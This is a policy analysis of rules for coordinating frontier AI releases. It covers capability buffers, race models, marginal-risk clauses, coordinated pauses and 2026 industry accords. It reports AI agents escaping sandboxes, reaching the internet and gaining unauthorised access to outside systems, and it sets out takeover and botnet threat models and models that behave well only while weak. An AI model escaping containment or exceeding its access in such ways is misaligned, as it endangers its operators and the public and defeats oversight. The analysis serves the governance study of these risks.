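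A fourfold rise in effective compute takes less time when progress is faster. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it takes 12 × ln(*m*)/ln(*g*) months to grow by a factor of *m*.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times (compute 3×, algorithms 3×) | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 15 times (compute 5×, algorithms 3×) | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
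| 30 times (compute 5×, algorithms 6×) | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 81 times (Anthropic's example of a doubled rate) | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

A developer that tests every six months and needs two more months to strengthen its safeguards must allow for eight months of progress. At 15-fold yearly growth, its models improve by a factor of about 6.1 in that time, so a sixfold buffer is slightly too small. The buffer would have to be almost tenfold at 30-fold growth and almost 19-fold at 81-fold growth. A fixed testing interval therefore gives less protection as progress speeds up. A trigger based on compute adjusts automatically, but it may require tests more often than anyone can do them well.

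Anthropic has since dropped both numbers, so no fixed rise in compute triggers an assessment. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force from July 2026, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, in addition to its separate analyses of significantly more capable or riskier models. The new rule can cover improvements that a compute figure would miss, but a group of rivals would find it hard to check.

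Anthropic had good reasons to give up the sixfold buffer. It admitted in 2024 that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish a buffer of that size, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later. By February 2026 it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and more of the assessment depended on subjective judgement. Precise buffers would have been most useful then, but the science still didn't support them.

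A shared protocol can keep a buffer without pretending to know its exact size. One possible clause is:

Before a major training run, the developer records the score range it expects for the model on each agreed test. Members retest after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months. If a score exceeds this range, the developer treats it as a capability jump. Evidence from earlier models then no longer counts towards a claim that the safeguards are sufficient, and testers must attack them again using the new model.

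A developer could avoid triggering the clause by recording very wide ranges, so members would need to review the forecasts. A waiting period after a jump could give testers time to finish their work. Jumps that don't show up in the agreed tests would still go undetected.

### The evidence on capability jumps

Results from 2026 support both the view that AI progress is abrupt and the view that it is steady. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, put the best AI score at about 0.5% when it released the test in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra 63% in September. Models also made abrupt gains on a practice network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test 32-step cyberattacks.

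The overall trend was much smoother. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Astra at 167 in September 2026. That gain of about 16 points a year is close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024.

These results are compatible, because steady progress in a basic skill can produce a sudden gain on a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a single mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%. Between the first case and the last, the success rate per step rises by less than a tenth, but the chance of finishing the attack rises about fifteenfold. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, so the actual numbers will differ, but most long tasks should show some of this effect.

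For a release protocol, performance on the long task usually matters more than the average score across many benchmarks. A company network is in danger once a model can complete the attack, and the average may hardly move when that happens. Testers can get earlier warning by recording how often a model completes each step as well as how often it finishes the whole task. If the step rate has risen from 90% to 95%, they have reason to expect a large change in the overall success rate soon, even if it is still below one in five.

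A model's performance can jump without new training. On the day Astra scored 63%, it also scored 99.9% on the same puzzles when the testers used different supporting software, which had features designed by OpenAI for managing the model's context. A buffer measured in training compute would not have registered this change, which is a strong argument for counting new tools as an upgrade.

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Epoch's index doesn't clearly show this. Amodei can see unreleased models that Epoch cannot, but the company he runs benefits from a reputation for having powerful models. Bengio and colleagues had concluded in February that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically.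 A protocol that has to work for several years should cope with all three possibilities, so it should allow for jumps even though average progress has so far been fairly predictable.

### One critical attempt or many smaller ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who want governments to halt development of more powerful AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity has to succeed on the first critical attempt. Researchers can study and correct AI systems that are too weak to overpower people. At some point they will have to rely on the same methods for a system that is strong enough, and if the methods fail then, nobody will be left to try again. Earlier successes are limited evidence that the methods will work, because the earlier systems could not have overpowered people.

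Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop some of the methods now used to train these models, has long expected more gradual change. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that the world economy would double in four years before it first doubled in one. He expected AI to transform the world quickly by historical standards, but thought people would live with fairly powerful systems before overwhelmingly powerful ones arrived. They could observe failures, improve their safeguards and use the weaker systems to help study the stronger ones. In 2023 he argued that good scaling policies, the kind of company framework that most release rules come from, could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not claim they would eliminate it, and he thought a well-enforced global pause would reduce it further.

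Even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, one of them will be the first that could cause an unrecoverable disaster, so gradual progress doesn't by itself answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Gradual progress matters less than whether earlier failures resemble the one that would be fatal. If they do, developers can learn from each and reach the critical model with safeguards that have already dealt with similar problems. But if models behave well only while they are too weak to gain from behaving badly, the earlier record could falsely reassure developers.

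The Hugging Face attack partly supports both Christiano's view and Amodei's. It served as a warning while doing fairly little harm, and OpenAI responded with monitoring that caught a later escape within minutes, which fits Christiano's picture. But OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents were responsible. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is roughly right, developers have only a few model generations in which to apply the lesson.

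The fourth premise is therefore stronger for some harms than for others. Even after a botnet attack on that scale, governments and companies could repair their systems and rewrite the protocol. Deaths from a biological attack would be irreversible, though society could still change its rules before another attack. After a permanent loss of human control, people would have no later chance to correct the rules. Publishing weights is also irreversible, even if no disaster follows. Drafters who reject Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction can still apply the reasoning behind it to these cases, and require the strongest evidence where a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

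So far, Christiano's expectation of broadly continuous progress has held up reasonably well for average ability and less well for particular dangerous tasks. There have also been useful warnings. But none of this puts an upper bound on the risk from the next model, so even if he is right about the pace of progress, it remains unproven that protection is sufficient.

### What partial protection buys

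Partial protection still prevents harm. In the example with three safeguards, the chance of complete failure falls from 14.5% with one safeguard to 5.1% with three. Over ten such releases with independent risks, the chance of at least one complete failure would fall from about 79% to about 41%. A 41% chance is still unsafe, but a protocol that achieved this reduction would be well worth having, provided that nobody described it as sufficient.

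Partial protection also stops some attackers more reliably than others. A filter that a specialist can beat after a month of work may defeat nearly everyone who tries for an afternoon, and many more people are in the second group. Logs and monitoring help even when they fail to prevent an attack, because staff can use them to learn how it happened and which safeguard to repair. Delay also helps if someone uses the time well. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, spent on making them behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

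The main danger of partial protection is that it makes people less careful. If safeguards halve the risk of each release, but a company responds by making three risky releases instead of one, the total risk rises by about half. A developer could also cite a long list of safeguards to justify giving a model access to systems that the developer would otherwise have kept separate. The protocol should require developers to state in each safety case whether the evidence shows that the safeguards reduce the risk or that the remaining risk is below the agreed limit. If the evidence shows only a reduction, the developer can ask for a narrower release and use it to collect better evidence.

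Members may still want to release a model when they can't support the stronger claim, perhaps because defenders urgently need the model. Littlewood and Strigini faced the same question about critical software. They thought a less demanding requirement could be legitimate, at least early in a system's life, but that setting one was a social and political decision about acceptable risk. It should not be justified by claiming more than the technical evidence could prove. The people exposed to the risk from frontier AI are mostly outside the companies, which is a strong reason not to leave that decision to the companies alone.

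## Why developers abandon restraint that rivals do not share

Collecting evidence that protection is sufficient takes time, and a developer that waits for it may lose customers, staff and its technical lead to rivals that don't wait. A company can therefore want the whole industry to be careful and still have good reason to hurry its own release.

### Two developers and one choice

Suppose developers A and B finish similar models in the same week. Each can release its model immediately or wait until it has better monitoring. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for each company, with A's first.

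| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B waits, company A scores 4 by releasing its model and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A scores 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. A does better by releasing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore release and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't solve it, because each company would still gain by breaking the promise.

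Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition for when holding back makes sense. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. Let *a* be A's score if both hold back, *b* if only A does, *c* if only A releases and *d* if both release. A should hold back if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

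With the scores in the table, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so A should release however much it trusts B. Suppose customers and courts punish a company that releases carelessly while its rival waits, so *c* falls from 4 to 2. The right side becomes *p* + 1, so A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't usually compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

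### A race with a chance of disaster

The payoff table allows only two choices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team decide how many precautions to give up. Their model has four main variables:

- Capability is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
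- Safety is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
- Hostility, *e*, is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is *n*.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

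Two teams, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, do not know their own capability or each other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, each has an even chance of winning. A team that drops to 0.49 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, because the AI has a 50% chance of working and the team cares who built it only if it works, so the gain is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. But the drop also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team wants to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

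The two teams can't stay at a safety level above 0.5. If both chose 0.8, a team that cut its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 and lose only 0.005, so both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5. In general, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is 1 or more. With five teams, the level falls to 0.2. Each team then has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects less harm from its own risk-taking, while a small cut in safety still improves its chances by as much as before.

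The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column here, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

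More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities never reduces the danger in this model and usually increases it. A team that knows it is weak will give up precautions, since it has little else to compete with. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the hostility. With hostility at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it.

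The 50% risk in the worked case depends on two assumptions. The first is how much speed a team can gain by giving up safety. If skill mattered twice as much (μ = 2), the risk with two uninformed teams would fall to zero. The second is that the teams are so hostile that the loser gains nothing from a rival's success. Halving that hostility also brings the risk to zero. A developer that finishes second in 2026 can still sell its model and try again with the next one, so the real race is probably less desperate. The model also leaves out courts, regulators and repeated dealings between the same companies. Its percentages are therefore not forecasts for 2026, but its account of what makes a race more dangerous is still useful.

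The result about information is a problem for a shared protocol, because members need to compare test scores. In November 2026 OpenAI published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common yardstick. A rival that learned it was close behind, or just ahead, might speed up. But Armstrong and colleagues considered only information about capability. Reliable information about a rival's safeguards would raise *p* in the earlier condition and make restraint more attractive. Members could therefore send detailed capability results to an outside evaluator and share evidence about safeguards more widely.

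### Five conditions for cooperation

Each term in that condition can change in a way that favours restraint, and Askell and colleagues name the five changes. High trust means a higher *p*. Shared upside means a higher score when everyone holds back, and low exposure means losing less by holding back alone. Low advantage means gaining less by releasing while others wait, and shared downside means a worse result for everyone when nobody holds back.

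Developers appeared to trust each other more in public than in their private decisions. According to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's call in September to slow down. But agreeing with an essay did not commit them to anything. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI acknowledged that it increasingly made major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Even an honest rival can be hard to trust, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has broken a promise or interpreted it differently.

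Shared restraint has a fairly large benefit if more time makes models safer. Amodei thinks it would, and he argues in his September essay that companies moving together could gain that time without giving up a commercial advantage. Developers that see less danger also see less benefit, which could partly explain Meta's refusal to coordinate on safety standards.

A developer that holds back alone is highly exposed to competitors because the leaders are so close. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei described a six-week delay as substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Investors add to the pressure. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow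 its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

The advantage of pressing ahead may be growing. If a better model helps to build the next one, a lead of a few weeks can grow. Askell and colleagues noted that rapid progress could make the race more like a one-shot game, in which companies have no later chance to reward restraint or punish cheating. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, rivals have less time to build trust through repeated dealings.

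Shared downside is probably the most favourable of the five. By August every major developer had reported cyber incidents involving its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A disaster at one company could expose all of them to lawsuits, restrictions and public anger. But a company can't lose more than it owns. A firm worth $1 trillion loses about the same in a disaster that costs the world $2 trillion as in one that costs $20 trillion, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the larger one.

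On this evidence, fear of disaster alone is unlikely to keep rivals cooperating. The companies agree that a reckless race would be bad for them, but each could still lose a lot by slowing down first. A protocol can help most by improving trust and reducing what a member loses if it slows down alone.

### How company rules allow for rivals

Some developers' frameworks include a marginal-risk clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards when a rival has already released a comparable model with weaker ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to act.

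OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set stricter conditions for weakening safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had acted and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would then have to announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's provision on security lets the company match what others apply to similar models and does not require it to do more.

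The reasoning is sound for one company at a time. In the invented biological example, members tolerate 0.1 percentage points of added risk a year, and an unprotected model adds 0.9. Once one such model is available, attackers gain little from a second, which might add only 0.05 points. That second model passes a test of marginal risk, and a third and fourth might too. The total added risk remains at least nine times the tolerated level. None of these companies has much reason to restore its safeguards first, because attackers could use another company's model. OpenAI's condition slows the decline, but each company could still keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the company below it.

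A marginal-risk clause reduces what a developer risks by holding back a model, since the developer can release it once a rival releases one. Some developers might refuse to sign a protocol without such a clause. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy pledged to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, although a marginal-risk clause in version 2.2 allowed it to lower its requirements when a rival had already gone ahead. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

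Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to study the most capable models. Amodei (2026) later called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks Anthropic has more influence on other companies when it is ahead of them.

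Critics reply that a promise with such an exception may never bind anyone. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's pledge to slow down only if every rival did so too "a pledge that never has to be kept". The race model makes this objection more precise. In the model, a self-interested leader already takes precautions in proportion to its lead when capabilities are public. A company that promises to pause only when it has a significant lead is therefore promising little more than it would do anyway, and the promise lapses when the race is closest and the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

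Anthropic is right that stopping alone might achieve little in a close race, since a less careful rival could take the lead. But rivals that believed its old pledge could expect Anthropic not to be the first to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and dropping the pledge removed that reason for trust. A promise tied to the conduct of named rivals could restore some of that trust if those rivals could realistically meet its conditions.

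### Developers that held back anyway

In the simple payoff table, nobody ever holds back alone. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, and Anthropic announced a longer delay in November.

OpenAI's slowdown in August followed the Hugging Face attack and evidence that Astra might have Critical cyber ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and did not resume its largest planned run until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

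OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Anthropic did not pause at first. Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. On 31 August, however, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI's example may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic also had its own reasons, since its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

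OpenAI's second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had also barred internet access.

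OpenAI later said that this pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but again gave no figure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about two days after the pause began, which shows that a company that pauses cannot count on its competitors to do the same. Anthropic must have prepared the launch well beforehand, so the timing is not evidence that it was exploiting OpenAI's absence.

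Both pauses also served OpenAI's own interests, because an agent that can leave its sandbox threatens the company that runs it. They are therefore better evidence that a developer will stop to repair its own systems than that it will give up an advantage to protect the public. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for companies to verify alignment internally.

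Anthropic's November delay is a better test because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. The company postponed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also planned to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make its successors more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

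Those transfers and the lost weeks are real sacrifices if Anthropic carried out the plan as described. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders couldn't see the original start date or the work itself, and that Anthropic alone decides when the model is safe enough to train. In October, Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", which is some evidence that the plan was genuine, since false statements to investors carry legal risk. Meanwhile, the company kept selling new models, including two released on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they didn't treat it as a disaster.

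OpenAI published an essay the same day but did not announce a matching delay in it. It called for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind, and pointed to the pause it had already taken. Anthropic's announcement was only days old in early December, so a rival might still delay too.

These cases count against the bleakest account of the race. Developers do hold back alone, at least for 11 days to six weeks, even without a promise from rivals to do the same. But the delays were shorter than the few months that often separate the leading companies, and most affected training that customers never see. A leader that uses part of its lead for safety is behaving much as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. None of the three cases shows what a company would do if making a model safe took a year and a rival was six weeks behind.

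### Does good practice pull rivals upward?

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". He claims that a company can show that a responsible practice works, and that competition for talent and customers will then push others to adopt it. He does not mean that careful companies should hurry to build powerful AI before careless ones do.

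Amodei's most detailed evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of a practice it was known for. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the payoff table, a developer gains less from refusing to copy a rival's restraint if it loses good researchers by doing so.

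Some independent evidence supports this mechanism. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, and Freedman told Axios that even more researchers would have left without the pause. Two Anthropic employees who had left by mid-September also criticised the industry's attention to safety. When researchers are scarce and willing to leave, a company has a commercial reason to listen to them.

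Practices have also spread in the way Amodei describes. Anthropic published the first scaling policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, and Altman soon said that OpenAI would use them too. Altman hoped, in turn, that other developers would build on OpenAI's safety cases for reinforcement learning, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

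The evidence is weaker than Amodei suggests. His account of hiring is an anecdote that benefits the company he heads, and nobody can observe what rivals would have done without Anthropic's example. Governments at Seoul pressed companies to publish frameworks, and the Hugging Face attack gave every developer a reason to accept closer scrutiny. Companies can also copy a practice in name only, as the large differences between their frameworks show.

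How much a developer sacrifices for a safety practice seems to matter more than how visible the practice is. Publishing a policy or giving an evaluator access takes staff time and may expose embarrassing faults, but it doesn't directly surrender a technical lead. Rivals copied these practices within months or even days. A long delay in training is a much larger sacrifice, and Anthropic stopped promising one in February when its competitors had not made the same commitment. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company accelerates the field even as it tries to raise others' standards.

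Practices that are visible, fairly inexpensive and attractive to staff may spread without a binding agreement, so the protocol can start with what the better companies already do. Rules that require a member to lose months while a rival catches up need stronger support. Amodei also wants more than a good example for such rules, and his November essay proposes legislation that would bind the whole industry.

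## Writing terms that competing developers could accept

A developer deciding whether to join a shared protocol will want to know what starts a release delay, which competitors also have to wait, and who can end the delay. If the protocol is vague on these points, developers can easily sign it and then ignore it.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme. Testers check a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If the model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. Other developers are notified of the failure and pause their own similar models. During the pause, the first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

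During the pause, developers also have to restrict access to similar models, including those already on sale, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for stopping. For example, a protocol might start a pause when more than 5 of 100 agreed attacks get past the safeguards, and end it only when fewer than 1 in 100 do. A small improvement would then not be enough to restart work.

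The scheme comes in four versions, from loosest to tightest.

| Version | Who triggers the pause | Who must follow | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | A developer that publishes a failed test | Nobody, though the public may press others to pause | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A developer that reports a failed outside test | Every developer that signed the contract | The developers together |
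| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | Every developer that hired the auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirement | A regulator, after an auditor's test | Every developer the law covers | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

In a variation on the pausing agreement, each developer would sign a separate contract with an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Competitors would then have no contract with one another, which might reduce the antitrust risk.

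Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor for the near term and a legal requirement eventually. The last column of the table supports that preference. Under a pausing agreement, the companies that decide when to restart lose money while they wait, so they share an interest in restarting early. An auditor doesn't have that interest, but a single private organisation could then hold up billions of dollars in revenue, and developers may not trust anyone with that much power. Alaga and Schuett also acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the benefits they expect.

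The least finished part of the scheme is the definition of "similar", which is left for later research. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber ability on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. If the Critical rating had triggered a coordinated pause, the two companies would have had to settle whether Opus 5.5 was similar to Astra while Anthropic was preparing to launch it. A test would work better than relying on the word "similar". When one member's model fails the test, every other member could have ten days to run the same test on its own best model, and would pause only if it could not rule out the same ability.

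Companies could also misuse the trigger. A leading company might report a false alarm to delay its competitors, and one that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Letting each member resume as soon as its own model passes would also help, because a false alarm could not then delay the others for long.

A pause on large training runs can produce the kind of capability jump it is meant to prevent. Developers could keep improving their algorithms on small models during the pause, then apply all the improvements at once when it ends. The first model trained afterwards might be much stronger than its predecessor, so members should build a new safety case for it, even if the safeguards on the old model are now excellent.

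### Promises that take effect when rivals sign

None of the four versions settles who signs first. One solution is a conditional commitment, which binds a developer only if named rivals make and keep the same promise.

In the earlier payoff table, two developers scored 3 each if both waited and 1 each if both released, while a developer that waited alone scored 0. Suppose company A signs a promise to wait that takes effect only if company B signs one too. If B refuses, A can release and score 1, as it would have done anyway. If B signs, both wait and A scores 3. Signing therefore can't leave A worse off, provided that both companies keep the promise. The condition makes signing safer but doesn't ensure compliance, because once both have signed, each could still raise its score from 3 to 4 by cheating.

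With more than two companies, the drafters have to decide how many must sign before the promise takes effect. Anthropic argued in June that a meaningful pause would need agreement among several developers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. But if every developer has to sign, any one of them can block the promise. Scientific American quoted a sceptic who predicted that, China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down", though in September Musk endorsed Amodei's call to do so. If only three of five companies have to sign, the promise takes effect sooner, but the three that wait may lose ground to the other two.

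One way round this is to sort the duties by cost. Reporting incidents doesn't give up a technical lead, so that duty can start with the first signature. A duty to delay a release can wait until the rivals that could exploit the delay have signed. A clause for a protocol whose longest delay is four months might read:

> Each member's duties to test its models, publish its thresholds and report incidents begin on the day it signs. The duty to delay a release begins when every developer less than four months behind the leader has signed. The outside evaluator lists these developers and reviews the list every three months. If a non-member is added to the list, it has 60 days to sign before members may suspend the duty to delay. Members may also suspend this duty if a member breaches it and does not remedy the breach within 14 days. Even during a suspension, members may not weaken the safeguards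 in their safety cases.

The list sets the longest delay at the same four months because a developer six months behind the leaders would still be about two months behind after they had waited that long. Under the last sentence, a developer may launch earlier because of a rival's bad conduct, but unlike under a marginal-risk clause, it may not weaken its safeguards.

Nobody can measure a lag in months precisely, so companies near the four-month line would argue about which side they were on. A newcomer could also free everyone else from the duty to delay by refusing to sign. Members may still prefer that risk to waiting while an unbound competitor overtakes them.

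### What was on offer in late 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had the widest support among American developers. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of controls and audits:

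- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any faults.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

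None of the layers specifies when a company should hold back a model. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord also lets each company choose its own auditor and doesn't set a common testing method. Two companies could therefore comply fully while applying very different standards.

The accord is based on the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is close to Meta's position, which may explain why Meta signed despite rejecting industry-wide coordination on safety. However, the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings may be the accord's most useful feature for a drafter, because they bring Meta and xAI together with the three developers planning a stricter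 arrangement. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

That stricter arrangement is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a working title for the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that they based it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It might support a version from the earlier table in which several auditors work to one standard. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information reported that they were going ahead without government oversight. In September this was still a plan, with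 no published enforcement powers. A drafter should not rely on it until it publishes its rules and a list of members.

Governments as well as companies backed the Paris call of November, but Google and Meta, which had both signed the accord, did not.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of agreement in their post for OpenAI, with evolving limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Such limits would address a large capability jump more directly than the accord does. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that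 broke the rules.

Perplexity, the proposed measure, is also incomplete because it might not reflect gains that come from better tools, such as Astra's higher score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when run with different supporting software. Altman and Brockman would use it alongside other evaluations, and a shared protocol would need to specify which ones.

Amodei published his own proposal the same day. One of its five principles is a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod" for the automation loop, as quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier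 model*. One reason to want such a limit is METR's finding, earlier in November, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Anthropic's 14-day trial also exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts. A shared version would at least need a single definition of safety work, since a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research at one company and product research at another.

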